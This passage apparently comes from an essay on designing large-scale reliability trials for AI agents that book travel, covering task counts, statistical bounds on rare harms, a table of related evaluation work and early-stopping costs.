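The larger trial would be expensive but not absurd for a product with millions of users. The tester would get most of the fares back and could reuse the money as refunds arrived. The trial would also need less than a fifth as many runs as ShellBench. Finding enough tasks would be harder, because ShellBench had only 100 and each new one needs a real request, a person's attempt and careful grading. Testing a 99.9% claim would take about 19,400 tasks, so the tester would probably have to rely on monitored use.

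Even the 1,940-task trial would provide little evidence about rare disasters. If it produced no serious harm, the upper bound on the rate of serious harm would still be about one booking in 650. Spending limits and restricted access would have to address the remaining risk.

Researchers have already built most of the parts, though in separate studies:

| Part of the trial | Closest existing work | What is missing |
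|---|---|---|
| Tasks from real requests | ShellBench | Developers invented the details |
| Secret tasks | Agents' Last Exam | It covers professional work |
| Many tasks, several runs each | Thinkingbox, with 507 tasks and 20 runs | A model plays the user |
| Paraphrases and faults | Rabanser and colleagues | Most faults were mild or brief |
| Live websites | ClawBench | It blocks the final order |
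| Completed purchases | Travelport and Visa trials | Partners agreed to take part, and no success rate is public |
| People as a baseline | OSWorld | It covers desktop tasks |
| Logged interventions | Anthropic's records of Claude Code | They don't show whether the work was right |
| Follow-up over weeks | Project Vend | It followed a single shop |
| Outside judges | METR's study with software maintainers | It covers only code |

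Finding out that an agent isn't ready costs less than a full trial, because the tester can stop after the thirteenth failure, when the agent can no longer pass. An agent that succeeded on 62.5% of requests, as Astra did on ShellBench, would reach that point after about 35 bookings, and the model use would cost less than $300.
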